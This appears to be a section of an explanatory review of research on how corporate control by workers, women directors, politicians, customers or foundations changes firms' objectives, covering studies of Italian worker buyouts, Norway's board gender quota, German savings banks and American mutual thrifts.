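An emissions target in a chief executive's contract may not reduce pollution if the bonus for meeting it is too small. Suppose the executive can earn €900,000 for profit and €100,000 for cutting emissions. New filters would meet the emissions target but lower profit enough to reduce the profit bonus by €150,000, so the executive does better by not installing them. If the company instead offers €800,000 for profit and €200,000 for emissions, the filters reduce the profit bonus by about €133,000 but earn the executive €200,000, so the executive installs them.

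*Codetermination and CEO compensation* (Bigus, Grahn and Kieslich) examined chief executives' pay at Germany's 160 largest listed companies from 2015 to 2022. It scored each company by the workers' share of board seats, their share of pay committee seats, and whether an employee was the board's deputy chair. Companies with higher scores were more likely to use performance targets related to employees, such as working conditions. They also tied a larger share of the chief executive's pay to results and deferred bonuses more often.

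There was weaker evidence that these companies made less use of stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive with an option to buy 1,000 shares at €50 makes €20,000 if the price rises to €70, but gets nothing whether it falls to €45 or to €10. Executives with options can therefore gain more from a successful gamble than they lose from a failed one. Workers may lose their jobs when a gamble fails, so they have good reason to prefer that executives receive deferred bonuses instead.

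Bigus and colleagues had expected that workers might object to variable pay because it can encourage risk-taking. They interpret its greater use as a sign that workers care more about the company's success than about that risk. Whatever the reason, the contracts mainly serve people who depend on the company for a long time. They help outsiders only where the harm would eventually cost the company money, for instance through a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. A deferred bonus gives an executive no reason to reduce legal pollution that nobody will trace to the company.

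These results are correlations, although they mostly held up under other measures and attempts to correct for selection. The French and German findings are compatible. Worker directors seem to influence what executives are paid for, but "social and environmental" covers staff training as well as river pollution, and only the pollution is an externality.

### Ratings and measured harm

Cavaco and colleagues also report that putting social and environmental criteria into pay contracts improves a company's performance on social responsibility. They estimated this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a company adopts such contracts and affects its performance only through that adoption. The second condition is hard to verify. For example, a company under public pressure may change its pay contracts and its conduct at the same time.

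Even if the effect is real, it does not necessarily mean less harm to outsiders. In *Employee participation as a new frontier in corporate social responsibility*, Crifo and Rebérioux (2024) equate social responsibility with environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Rating agencies often combine these into a single score, and part of the environmental score may depend on what a company has promised or disclosed. A company's ESG score can therefore rise while its pollution gets worse.

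| Part of the score | Weight | Before worker directors | After worker directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of employees | 50% | 50 | 70 |
| Environmental policies | 25% | 40 | 80 |
| Measured emissions | 25% | 60 | 50 |
| Total score | | 50 | 67.5 |

The company has improved its training and published a climate plan, so its total score has risen by more than a third, even though its emissions have increased. Worker directors have an obvious reason to improve training, so a higher total is very little evidence of whether they care about people who live near the factory. Researchers would need to report each part of the score separately and, within the environmental part, separate promises such as the climate plan from results such as emissions.

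Measured emissions can also mislead. Suppose a manufacturer closes its foundry and buys metal parts from a supplier. Its own emissions fall, but the supplier's rise, and the air may be no cleaner. If worker directors keep the foundry open to save jobs, their company will look dirtier than a competitor that outsourced the same work. A fair comparison would therefore include suppliers' emissions. It would also use both total emissions and emissions per euro of sales, since a growing company can lower the second figure while polluting more.

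Protecting jobs could raise or lower emissions. Worker directors might support a cleaner furnace because it commits the company to a plant for another 20 years, but they might also resist closing a coal-fired unit that employs 300 people. If Gleason and colleagues are right that worker directors accept overproduction, some factories are using energy and materials to make goods that nobody has ordered.

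Researchers could use the French laws for a more direct test, based on the earlier example of factory dust and chimney smoke. They could compare each plant's emissions before and after worker directors joined the board, and separate the ways of cutting pollution that protect jobs from those that threaten them.

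## Do worker-controlled firms pursue different goals?

Worker-controlled firms tend to have smaller pay gaps than similar conventional firms, and they change their headcount less when sales rise or fall. Worker directors with a third of the seats have had much smaller effects, so a majority of votes may matter. But workers who gain control of a firm usually also gain a share of its profits and put their own money at risk, so the effect of the votes is hard to isolate.

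Most worker cooperatives started out as cooperatives, and their founders may differ from other people who start companies. Researchers can reduce this selection problem by studying conventional firms that became cooperatives.

### Italian workers who bought their firms

When the owners of a struggling Italian company want to liquidate it, its employees can form a cooperative and buy the assets. They put in their severance pay, unemployment benefits and sometimes savings, and a state-backed agency can match their money and lend them more. By law, employees hold at least two thirds of the votes in a worker cooperative, normally with one vote each.

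*Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) compares 93 of these buyouts with 326 firms that stayed under conventional ownership. The comparison firms had also restructured, meaning that the old company closed and a new one opened with most of the same staff. Otherwise, the effects of financial distress might have been mistaken for effects of worker control. Three years before the change, each buyout firm was in the same fifth of the sample as its comparison firms for average pay, size and hiring rate. Benveniste then estimated the effects of the buyouts using difference-in-differences.

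| Outcome | Estimated effect of a buyout | 95 percent interval | Buyouts in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average base pay | −9% | −12% to −5% | 93 |
| Base pay near the top (90th percentile) | −13% | −17% to −8% | 93 |
| Base pay in the middle (median) | −5% | −9% to −2% | 93 |
| Base pay near the bottom (10th percentile) | −4% | −8% to +1% | 93 |
| Total pay, with assumed dividends | +2% | −2% to +7% | 34 |
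| Value added per worker | +14% | −6% to +39% | 34 |
| Assets per worker | −21% | −47% to +18% | 34 |

Chance may have helped decide which workforces tried a buyout. At Cartiera Pirinoli, a paper mill, a bankruptcy trustee suggested the idea after a group of outside buyers withdrew. The ceramics workers who founded Greslab had no previous contact with cooperatives and heard of the idea from an accountant. The comparison is fair if workers elsewhere would also have tried a buyout had someone told them about it. But these workers also had to risk their own money, and people are more likely to do that if they believe in their plant and trust their colleagues. Benveniste found that the two groups of firms had staff of similar age and length of service, though workers at the buyout firms were somewhat more likely to come from the same town.

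### Lower pay at the top

Workers' base pay fell after they took control, although the hold-up argument might lead one to expect them to vote themselves large raises. Members of a cooperative can also receive part of its profit at the end of the year, but the social security records leave these dividends out. Benveniste therefore estimated them for the 34 buyout firms with usable accounts, assuming that workers received as much of any profit as the law allows.

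The resulting estimate of total pay is probably too high. Base pay fell by only about 5 percent in those 34 firms, so the assumed dividends were worth between 7 and 8 percent of pay. If dividends were worth as much at all 93 firms, where base pay fell by 9 percent, total pay would have fallen by about 1 percent. Records from a cooperative federation suggest that profitable buyout firms pay a dividend only about 72 percent of the time, which would make the fall about 3 percent. These rough calculations suggest that workers gained little or no extra pay from owning the firm.

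Replacing wages with dividends does not show that a firm has a new objective. A conventional owner might also want to pay less in bad years and more in good ones, but workers may not trust an owner to share the profit later. They have more reason to trust a board they elect. Dividends are also exempt from social security contributions, so tax may explain part of the switch.

The narrower pay gaps are better evidence of a different goal. The estimated cuts would reduce a typical worker's base pay from, say, €30,000 to about €28,400, and a senior worker's from €50,000 to about €43,700. The pattern was similar among people who worked at the same firm before and after the buyout, so departures of highly paid staff don't fully explain it. It was weaker in the 34 firms with accounts, where the differences between high and low earners were not statistically significant.

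Buyout firms also became about 15 percentage points more likely to have no managers. An earlier version of the study, also titled *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste 2025), suggests that this happened because managers left and the firms did not replace them.

The conventional owners could also have saved money by cutting senior pay, but they may have feared losing good people. Burdín (2016), in *Equality Under Threat by the Talented*, found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay had more equal pay and that their most able members were more likely to quit. A firm that accepts such losses to keep pay more equal trades off its goals differently from most conventional firms.

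In the year after the Italian buyouts, employment at the firms was about 36 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the gap closed only after two years. The records do not show whether the workers who left had quit or the new cooperative had left them out. Benveniste thinks most of them quit, because joining meant risking their own money. Representatives of a large cooperative association also said that buyouts very rarely involve laying off ordinary staff.

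Other research finds lower pay in cooperatives even with dividends included. Pencavel and colleagues followed Italian workers from 1982 to 1994 and found that the same person earned about 14 percent less in a cooperative than in a conventional firm. At the time, Italian cooperatives did not have to pay the minimum rates in national union agreements, which may explain part of the gap. The estimate also depends on people who moved between the two kinds of firm, and they may not be typical.

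In *Employee-Owned Firms and the Careers of Young Workers*, Burdin and Garcia-Louzao (2023) found that people in Spain whose first job was in a cooperative earned about 8 percent less over their first 15 years of work than people who started elsewhere. They did not seem less able, and they were less likely to quit or be dismissed. Perhaps they accepted lower pay in return for security and a say in how the firm ran. But employers rewarded experience in cooperatives less than experience elsewhere, so some of these workers may have stayed because they had few better offers.

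### Productivity, investment and survival

Much of the measured productivity gap between Italian cooperatives and conventional firms probably reflects which firms are cooperatives, rather than the effect of worker control. Benveniste found that cooperatives produced about 30 percent less value per worker, after adjusting for industry and province. The gap disappeared when Benveniste compared buyout firms with similar restructured firms instead.

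The matched estimate is still imprecise, compatible with anything from a small loss of productivity to a very large gain. Accounts are also missing for most of the 34 buyout firms in the year just before the change, when some may have been collapsing faster than the comparison firms.

Another reason for caution is that several estimates changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study. In the 2025 version, which covered 26 buyouts, Benveniste estimated that total pay was about 5 percent lower and that value added per worker was also lower, though neither result was significant. Revenue per worker was 28 percent lower. The 2026 version included many older buyouts and matched firms on different characteristics. The estimates for total pay and value added became positive, and the fall in revenue per worker shrank to 12 percent and was no longer significant. The cuts in base pay, the narrower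 pay gaps and the loss of managers appear in both versions, so they are more reliable than the study's findings on efficiency.

The investment estimates do not rule out the problem that Bowles and Gintis discussed, in which members who will soon leave vote against long-lived machines. The change in assets per worker could be anywhere between a fall of almost half and a rise of nearly a fifth. Even a precise estimate of no change would be hard to interpret, because Italian cooperatives must put at least 30 percent of their profits into reserves that members can never withdraw. This rule may keep investment up even when members would rather take the money.

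After adjusting for industry in older Italian data, Pencavel and colleagues found more cooperatives than conventional firms with very little capital per worker, but also more with a great deal. This does not fit the simple view that cooperatives are short of capital.

Buyout firms seem to survive at least as well as comparable conventional firms. Their five-year survival rate was 13 percentage points higher in the 2026 version, but only 1.5 points higher in the 2025 version. Flexible pay probably helps, since a firm that owes its workers less in a bad year is less likely to run out of money. Subsidised loans may help too, although the comparison firms could use other public credit schemes.

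A cooperative may also stay open after a conventional owner would have shut it. Shareholders gain from closing a firm if they can earn more by investing the money elsewhere, but members gain only if they can also find jobs that pay as well. Staying open protects the members but may tie up money and labour that other firms could use better.

Rescues of failing companies are not typical of cooperatives. The Nation reports research by the economist Virginie Pérotin, which found that more than eight in ten new French worker cooperatives between 1997 and 2001 were started from scratch. Rescues can also have different results in other countries. *Worker takeovers* (Dean, 2024) found that workers who took over bankrupt firms in Uruguay earned less than people in conventional firms or other cooperatives. But takeovers there often involved strikes and factory occupations, and the firms stood idle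 for an average of 14 months, so worker control may not be the reason for the lower pay.

### Do cooperatives shrink when prices rise?

Ward's model predicts that a cooperative will shed members when its product becomes more valuable. Pencavel and colleagues tested related predictions on about 2,000 Italian cooperatives and more than 150,000 conventional workplaces. They measured how far each firm's sales were above or below its trend and looked at what else changed.

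| When sales are 10 percent above trend | Cooperatives | Conventional firms |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | about 1% higher | 0.3% to 0.5% higher |
| Employment | about 2.5% higher | almost 4% higher |
| Capital | about 2% higher | about 2% higher |

Cooperatives hire more workers when business is good, but they hire fewer than conventional firms do and put more of the gain into pay. This fits the milder version of Ward's idea, in which pay absorbs part of the shock.

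This is a weaker test of the extreme version than it looks, because it uses sales rather than prices. In the earlier numerical example, the cooperative's output fell by just enough to cancel out the price rise, so its sales did not change. A firm that behaved exactly as Ward predicted could therefore shed a third of its members without this method detecting it. Hiring can also raise sales, so the data do not show which came first.

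Ward's other odd prediction was that a cooperative would grow when its fixed costs rose. In the same example, a 10 percent rise in fixed costs made the cooperative grow by 21 percent. Pencavel and colleagues used payments on long-term debt as a measure of fixed costs and found almost no link with employment in their main estimates. Debt payments are an imperfect measure, but an effect as large as the one in the example should probably still have shown up.

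Burdín and Dean (2009), in *New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives*, studied every cooperative in Uruguay's social security records from 1996 to 2005. Their results suggest that cooperatives adjust pay more and jobs less than conventional firms. However, a survey of Uruguayan cooperatives by Alves, Burdín and colleagues found that both pay and employment varied less over time than in conventional firms. Steadier employment is therefore the more consistent finding. Whether members accept less predictable incomes in return may depend on how much a cooperative saves in good years.

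### Cooperative farms in El Salvador

In 1980 El Salvador's military government seized the farms of anyone who owned more than 500 hectares in total and turned them into cooperatives run by the people who worked there. Owners with slightly less land kept their farms. *Cooperative Property Rights and Development* (Montero, 2021) used this threshold in a regression discontinuity design. Because the rule depended on an owner's total land, the study could compare cooperatives with privately owned farms of similar size. The government prepared the reform in secret, so owners had little chance to avoid it by selling land.

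By 2007, the share of land under sugarcane and coffee was 59 percentage points lower on the cooperatives than on the conventional farms, and the share under maize and beans was 42 points higher. The cooperatives also had lower yields of sugarcane and coffee but higher yields of maize.

Montero's explanation is that members can share the income from some crops more easily than from others. Sugarcane and coffee go to a central plant for processing, so everyone can see how much the crops earn, and a majority can vote to divide the money. If 50 members split the coffee income equally, someone who picks an extra $100 worth gets only $2 of it. A member who grows extra maize can eat it or quietly sell it, keeping the full benefit. Members therefore have more reason to grow maize and to work hard at it.

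If this is right, worker control can change what a firm produces without anyone intending it. The majority votes to share income, and that affects which crops the firm grows. The same vote would do less damage in a business where members can easily see how hard their colleagues work.

The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes, because each yield comparison covers only 37 to 59 farms. The study also does not show whether cooperative farms were less productive overall. Their estimated revenue per hectare was about 30 percent lower, but the interval runs from roughly 64 percent lower to 49 percent higher.

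Montero originally reported in *Cooperative Property Rights and Development* that cooperative workers had higher and more equal incomes. In a comment on the paper, Kjelsrud, Kotsadam and Rogeberg (2023) found that three quarters of the worker records were duplicates. The paper had also measured income gaps on many farms with fewer than five workers in the data, sometimes only one. After they removed the duplicates and applied Montero's own minimum of five workers, at most one observation remained on the cooperative side of the threshold. The data therefore provide no credible evidence about incomes or inequality, and Montero published an *Erratum* (2023). The mistakes did not affect the crop results.

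### Workers without a vote

A cooperative can employ people without making them members. Suppose each member earns €50,000 and a new worker would add €45,000 to the cooperative's income. If it hires the newcomer for €35,000, the members share a gain of €10,000. If it admits the newcomer as an equal member, the existing members' incomes fall slightly. Members who care only about their own pay would always hire newcomers rather than admit them, and the cooperative would gradually become a conventional employer owned by some of its workers.

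Laws limit cooperatives' use of hired workers who are not members. Uruguayan cooperatives lose a payroll tax exemption if they have more than one hired worker for every five members. Italian worker cooperatives must pay at least half of their wage bill to members. Actual membership is well above that minimum, at about 85 percent of workers in a survey of 49 Italian cooperatives in the 1980s and over 80 percent in the Italian buyouts.

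Pencavel and colleagues report that non-members are more likely than members to lose their jobs when business turns bad. A member who loses a job can expect help finding work at another cooperative. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on German boards, which protected skilled workers but not unskilled workers, who rarely held seats. However, non-members are often apprentices or on probation, and conventional firms also tend to dismiss such people first. A comparison of members and non-members who do the same job and joined the firm at the same time would be more informative.

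### People outside the firm

The studies of Italian and Spanish cooperatives measured pay, jobs and business results. They didn't measure pollution, accidents or harm to neighbours, so they can't show whether worker-controlled firms treat outsiders better.

Members often live near their workplace, so they bear some of the local damage. Suppose a factory's smoke does €100 of harm a year to each of a town's 3,000 residents, or €300,000 in all. The factory's 100 members and their families make up 300 of those residents and suffer €30,000 of the harm. If a filter that stops the smoke costs €20,000 a year, the members will buy it, while an owner who lives elsewhere and cares only about profit will not. If it costs €150,000, selfish members will refuse, although the filter would save the town twice that amount. Carbon dioxide does its damage all over the world, so the members' share of the harm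 is close to zero wherever they live.

Montero's Salvadoran study has some evidence about local communities. Cooperative workers had better access to public goods, including those the government provides, and Montero suggests that cooperatives are better at bargaining with local officials. If a cooperative obtains a new road, its neighbours can use it too. But if officials would otherwise have built that road for another village, the cooperative gains at that village's expense.

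### Does something change at 50 percent?

Benveniste argues that an important shift occurs once workers hold more than half the votes. The ratio of high pay to median pay fell by about 8 percent in the Italian buyouts, compared with at most 1.4 percent in studies of weaker forms of worker representation.

| | German boards, one third of seats | German boards, half of seats | Italian buyouts |
|---|---|---|---|
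| Workers' voting power | Shareholders can outvote them | Chair can break ties against them | At least two thirds of all votes |
| Who receives the profit | Shareholders | Shareholders | Mostly members and the firm's reserves |
| Workers must invest | No | No | Yes |
| Average pay | No clear change | Estimates from −3% to +7% | Base pay lower, total pay about the same |
| Pay gaps | No clear change | No clear sign of narrowing | Narrower |

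There is good reason to expect a jump near 50 percent, because directors can outvote the rest of the board on every contested decision once they hold a majority. But the Italian data can't show where the change happens, because the buyouts took workers from no votes to at least two thirds. The figures for weaker representation also come from other countries, and mostly from firms that were not in distress.

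Ownership changed along with control. Members had their own money in the firm and a claim on its profits, and those who stayed had chosen to take that risk. A claim on profits could make people work harder or accept a lower wage even if they had no votes. The Salvadoran reform has the same problem, because workers there received the land as well as the right to run the farm.

Votes explain the narrower pay gaps better than they explain the other results. A majority of ordinary workers can gain from cutting senior salaries by more than junior ones, whereas a share of the profits gives nobody an obvious reason to do so. But the cause may be specifically the rule of one vote per person. If members had voted in proportion to the money they had invested, senior staff with larger savings might have blocked the cuts.

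These results are weak evidence of how a company would behave if workers had most of the board seats and shareholders kept the profits. In a cooperative, a raise of €1,000 for every member reduces the profit that the members could share or invest in their firm. In a company with outside shareholders, the raise would reduce the shareholders' profit instead. Workers would therefore have a stronger reason to raise their own pay, which would make the company less attractive to investors. To learn how such a company behaves, researchers would have to find a reform that gave workers a majority of the board votes but left the profits with shareholders.

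## Do quotas and publicly appointed directors change firms?

Norway's gender quota probably did not cause the large fall in company value that an influential early study reported. Companies subject to the quota seem to have made fewer job cuts, and quotas elsewhere have coincided with better environmental scores and somewhat lower carbon emissions. The evidence is clearer that German savings banks with local politicians on their boards lend more in election years.

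A gender quota limits whom shareholders can elect, but shareholders still choose the board, so studies of quotas mostly test whether directors' personal values and experience matter. Politicians on the boards of savings banks also have to please voters, so those banks are a better test of how loyalty to people other than shareholders affects a firm.

### Norway's quota and company value

Norway's gender quota for public limited companies covers only the directors whom shareholders elect. A board with five such directors needs at least two women, and a board with six needs three. In December 2005 the government gave existing companies two years to comply or face liquidation. Women held about 5 percent of these seats in 2001 and about 40 percent by early 2008.

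In *The Changing of the Boards* (2012), Ahern and Dittmar concluded that the quota was very costly for shareholders. Over five trading days around 22 February 2002, when the trade minister unexpectedly backed a quota in a newspaper interview, share prices of companies with all-male boards did about 3.5 percentage points worse than those of companies with at least one woman director. Ahern and Dittmar also estimated that the quota later reduced Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets, by 20 percent or more at companies with all-male boards.

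Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, noticed that the minister had withdrawn his support on the Saturday. They repeated the analysis day by day and found no clear movement on the Friday, but on the Monday share prices fell by about 2 percent relative to those of similar American companies. If the fall was a reaction to the news, investors were disappointed that a quota had become less likely.

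More likely, the fall was chance. Ahern and Dittmar had treated the 94 companies' returns as independent, but share prices tend to rise and fall together. If N companies' returns have an average correlation of ρ, treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 94 companies and a typical correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard error is about 3.2 times what it would be if the companies were independent, so the 94 provide only as much information as nine independent ones. After Eckbo and colleagues corrected for this, neither the Friday nor the Monday result was significant.

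They also examined four later announcements that made the quota more likely. Only one coincided with a significant change in share prices, a rise on 8 March 2002. Parliament approved a large gas field that day, and shares in foreign oil companies listed in Oslo rose too, although the quota did not apply to them.

Eckbo and colleagues conclude that the quota cost companies a negligible amount, but these tests are too imprecise to establish that. If the uncorrected margin of error were 1.5 percentage points, the corrected one would be nearly 5, and a loss of 3 percent could easily go undetected.

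They make a stronger case against the estimated fall in Tobin's Q. Companies chose when to add women, so Ahern and Dittmar used each company's share of women directors in 2002 as an instrumental variable for how much the quota changed its board. This method is valid only if the 2002 share has no other connection with later changes in the company's value.

But the estimated loss appears only in 2008, during the financial crisis. Larger companies did better in the crisis, and companies with more women directors in 2002 were larger. Eckbo and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the 2002 share of women with 2002 sales, which suggests that the original method was measuring the effect of company size. The estimate was also no longer statistically significant when they left out five government-controlled companies, and it shrank by almost two thirds when they used boards from 2001.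 Many companies had started adding women in spring 2002, so the 2002 boards already partly reflected the proposed law.

In *Gender Diversity in Corporate Boards*, Kuzmina and Melentyeva (2022) found that having more women directors raised Tobin's Q and shareholders' returns across several European countries, and that greater risk-taking did not explain the gain. They relied on the rounding of quotas to whole people, which can leave similar companies with different shares of women. If a law requires 40 percent women and rounds to the nearest person, a board of eight needs three women (38 percent) and a board of nine needs four (44 percent).

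Companies can respond to a gender quota by changing the size of their boards. In Norway, boards of four and six must be half women, while boards of five need only 40 percent. In Eckbo and colleagues' data, the share of companies with exactly five shareholder-elected directors rose from 26 percent in 2001 to 43 percent in 2008. Comparisons based on this rounding are therefore more reliable if they use board sizes from before the rule.

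### Fewer job cuts

In *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?*, Matsa and Miller (2012) studied what the Norwegian companies did after the quota by comparing 104 listed companies with similar unlisted ones. They then made the same comparison in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. If, for example, profits fell by 5 points more at listed companies than at unlisted ones in Norway, but by only 1 point more in the other countries, they would attribute the remaining 4 points to the quota.

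After the quota, the chance that an affected company would cut its workforce by more than 1 percent in a given year fell by 25 percentage points relative to the comparison companies. Cuts of that size occurred in about 32 percent of all observations, so the effect is very large. Labour costs rose by 4.1 percent of assets, and annual profits fell by the same amount. Revenues, other costs and acquisitions changed little. The effects were strongest at companies that had no women directors in 2006.

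The effect on total employment is less certain. Matsa and Miller's main estimate is that affected companies employed 36 percent more people than they otherwise would have. When they gave less weight to companies with unusual results, one estimate of the increase fell to about 12 percent.

Eckbo and colleagues challenged the finding on profits. They also found a fall in data up to 2009, but it disappeared when they extended the data to 2013. Looking at each year separately, they found lower profits only in 2008 and higher profits in 2013. They attributed the temporary fall to the financial crisis, which may have hurt listed companies more than unlisted ones.

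Miller replied that a company that keeps its staff in a recession should earn less at the time and then recover faster than its competitors. The later data fit this explanation and the crisis explanation equally well. Eckbo and colleagues re-examined profits rather than job cuts, so the finding on job cuts still stands. Matsa and Miller had found no similar difference in employment at listed Norwegian companies during the previous global recession, which makes it less likely that such companies just behave differently in a slump.

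The new directors may have cared more about employees, or they may have expected the company to need those employees again. Only the first motive would mean the firm's objective had changed. If profits fully recovered, shareholders may have given up little, and it is hard to tell which motive the directors had.

German companies where workers hold half the seats also protected jobs in slumps. The Norwegian result suggests that a board can become more protective of jobs even when workers gain no new votes. However, many Norwegian boards already had worker directors. On a board with five shareholder-elected directors and two worker directors, two women elected under the quota could form a majority with the workers. The same quota might save fewer jobs in a country without worker directors.

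### Environmental scores and pollution

Hsu, Li and Pan (2024), in *The Eco-Gender Gap in Boardrooms*, cite a survey in which 66 percent of women directors and 45 percent of men prioritised reducing the impact of climate change even if it affected short-term financial results. To find out whether such views affect companies, they studied a 2018 California law that required every public company headquartered in the state to have at least one woman director by the end of 2019.

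Researchers matched 57 Californian companies that had no women directors in 2018 with similar companies in other states that also had none. About nine in ten of the Californian companies appointed a woman in the first year. Over the next few years, their environmental scores rose significantly relative to the matched companies. They also rose relative to Californian companies that already had at least two women directors, so other Californian laws are probably not the explanation.

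This is good evidence that the quota raised scores, which average ratings for emissions, use of resources and innovation. But like the ESG scores described earlier, these scores can rise without pollution falling. Hsu and colleagues could not repeat the test with pollution-prevention records or negative environmental news, because almost none of the matched companies had any.

Their evidence on pollution comes from following a larger sample of American companies and plants over time. *Board Gender Diversity Reform and Corporate Carbon Emissions* (Barroso, Duan and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,883 companies from 2002 to 2019 in 50 countries, some of which introduced quotas or voluntary codes.

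| Outcome | Difference in women directors | Estimated difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental score, US companies | 10.7 percentage points more | +0.8 points out of 100 |
| Pollution-prevention practices, US plants | 8.4 percentage points more | +20% |
| Toxic waste produced, US plants | 8.6 percentage points more | −2.7% |
| Emissions from operations and purchased energy, 50 countries | One more woman, after a reform | −4.0% |
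| Supply-chain emissions, 50 countries | One more woman, after a reform | −2.6% |

The American figures are correlations, and pressure from investors could lead a company both to appoint more women and to clean up its plants. Companies with more women directors also had higher overheads, about $12 million a year for the 10.7-point difference, but probably only part of that is environmental spending. In *What Do Women Bring to the Boardroom?*, a summary of their research, Hsu and colleagues call the links with environmental scores and news modest.

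In the international figures, companies with more women directors had higher emissions than other companies before the reforms, after adjustment for size and other characteristics. The 4.0 percent is the change in that relationship after a reform. For example, if an extra woman was associated with 3 percent higher emissions before a reform, she would be associated with roughly 1 percent lower emissions afterwards. Companies decided how many women to appoint, and those that appointed more may already have been planning to cut emissions.

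Two of Barroso and colleagues' results support the view that the reforms reduced emissions. They found no sign that emissions were already falling in the years just before a reform. Supply-chain emissions also fell along with companies' own, whereas one would expect them to rise if companies had merely moved dirty work to their suppliers. However, their data provider estimates emissions for companies that do not report them, and these estimates may miss changes that a board makes at a particular plant.

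The estimated effect of binding laws was 40 percent larger than that of voluntary codes for direct emissions and 85 percent larger for supply-chain emissions. *Female board representation and carbon performance* (Orazalin, Ntim and Malagila, 2025) similarly found that having more women directors was associated with lower emissions in countries with quotas, but not in countries with only a code. Countries that pass quotas may also have stricter climate policies, so the difference may not come from the quotas alone.

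If these effects are real, a director's values can reduce harm to outsiders, at least slightly. But a quota gives those outsiders no vote. Norwegian directors typically serve two-year terms, and the largest shareholder of a listed company holds 35 percent of the shares on average. If a woman director pushes for more environmental spending than the shareholders will accept, they can replace her with a woman who agrees with them.

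### Politicians on the boards of savings banks

Counties and municipalities formally own Germany's savings banks. Local politicians sit on the supervisory boards, which the mayor or county administrator usually chairs, and often on the credit committees. They may therefore be able to win votes by making credit easier to get before an election.

Englmaier and Stowasser (2014), in *Electoral cycles in savings bank lending*, tested whether elections affect lending by comparing savings banks with cooperative banks, which do similar business in the same places but lack the political connections. Counties in different German states also vote in different years. A local boom should raise lending at both kinds of bank, but politics should affect only the savings banks, and only when their own county votes.

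One study found that savings banks systematically adjusted their lending to the local electoral cycle. The extra lending reduced the banks' profits, and more loans went into default about three years after an election. *Electoral Credit Supply Cycles Among German Savings Banks* also found that these banks made more loans in election years and offered borrowers better terms. Its results match evidence from politically controlled banks in other countries.

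The comparison could exaggerate the increase in total lending. If a firm borrows €1 million from a savings bank instead of a cooperative bank, the gap between the two banks' lending widens by €2 million, even though total lending in the town hasn't changed. But the lower profits and later defaults suggest that the savings banks also made loans they would normally have refused or charged more for.

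These banks are giving up profit to pursue a different objective. The timing of the extra lending suggests that politicians care about being re-elected. If they simply thought local businesses needed more credit, they could support extra lending every year. Some borrowers benefit, while the municipality that owns the bank bears part of the cost.

Public ownership alone might explain these results, since a mayor can influence a municipal bank in ways other than through its board. *Electoral Cycles in Bank Lending Explained* compared 294 savings banks between 2006 and 2016 that had different numbers of politicians on their governing bodies. It links electoral cycles in lending to having a politician as chair and to having a high share of politicians on the board. This suggests that the board seats themselves matter, although places that put more politicians on the board may also have more competitive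 elections or weaker bank managers.

### State shareholders and presidential appointees

A government that owns shares in a company can influence it without reserved board seats. Norway's government promised in March 2002, almost four years before the quota became mandatory, that companies it owned would comply within a year. Four of the five government-controlled companies in Eckbo and colleagues' sample met the proposed quota that year, and the fifth did so in 2003. Most other companies moved far more slowly, and women held only about 15 percent of board seats in late 2005.

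The state-controlled companies evidently followed their main shareholder's policy before the law required it. This is limited evidence of directors' loyalty to the state, because appointing women may have cost the companies little. They were also large, and large companies tended to have more women directors anyway. To test how closely directors will follow a state shareholder's wishes, researchers would need to study a policy that clearly reduced profits, such as keeping an unprofitable plant open.

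The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 gave Comsat, an American satellite company with private shareholders, 15 directors. The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, telephone and other communications companies that held shares elected six, and the remaining shareholders elected six. The three appointees could not outvote the other directors if those directors were united, but they could decide the result if the two shareholder groups disagreed, for example over how much Comsat should charge the telephone companies that were both its owners and its customers.

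Comsat shows that an American company can combine private ownership with government-appointed directors, but it is poor evidence of what those directors achieve. Federal regulators also supervised the company, so any decision that favoured the public could have been due to the regulators. There was no similar company without presidential appointees to compare it with.

A mayor who chairs a savings bank gains personally when a well-timed loan pleases local voters, but a presidential appointee with a fixed term might gain little from pleasing the president and even less from pleasing the public. A law that lets officials appoint directors may therefore have little effect unless those officials monitor the directors and can refuse to reappoint them. However, the savings banks show the danger of closer political control, since directors who depend on the next election may try to win votes at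 the public's expense.

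## What changes when customers, charities or foundations control a firm?

Firms without profit-seeking owners often take less financial risk, but they don't reliably do more for the people they exist to help. American savings institutions owned by their depositors failed much less often than shareholder-owned ones after the 2000s housing boom. Danish companies controlled by foundations borrow less and last longer, though part of that difference comes from which companies come under foundation control. But non-profit hospitals responded to a financial incentive as strongly as for-profit ones.

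Nobody above the boards of these organisations can take the profits for themselves. This makes them the closest parallel to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, and raises the question of who holds such boards to account.

### Savings institutions that belong to their customers

A mutual is a firm owned by its customers, with no shareholders. Many American thrifts, which take deposits and lend mostly to home buyers, are mutuals, while others have shareholders. Both kinds operate under the same regulations, which makes them unusually easy to compare. Credit unions are a larger group, with $2.3 trillion in assets, but all are mutuals, so there are no shareholder-owned credit unions to compare them with.

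Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, followed 1,160 thrifts with less than $10 billion in assets. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3 percent of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5 percent of the shareholder-owned thrifts.

Some of that gap has other causes, so they adjusted for each thrift's capital, earnings and types of loan, and for local falls in house prices and employment. In their model, a thrift with average characteristics had a 2.5 percent chance of failing, which rose to 4.4 percent if it had shareholders. The 2.5 percent figure is an average over both kinds of thrift, and a rough calculation from it gives about 1.7 percent for a mutual with the same characteristics. After adjustment, a thrift with shareholders was therefore about two and a half times as likely to fail as a mutual, rather than five times.

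This adjustment may remove too much, because ownership can affect what a thrift lends for. Construction and land development loans were the only type of lending that predicted failure. From 2001 to 2006, mutuals increased these loans, as a share of their assets, by 1.8 percentage points less than comparable shareholder-owned thrifts, a large difference given that the typical thrift had only 3.6 percent of its assets in such loans. Mutuals also grew more slowly. Their capital appeared better able to absorb swings in profit, but that difference was no longer significant once Balla and colleagues corrected for thrifts that had dropped out of the sample.

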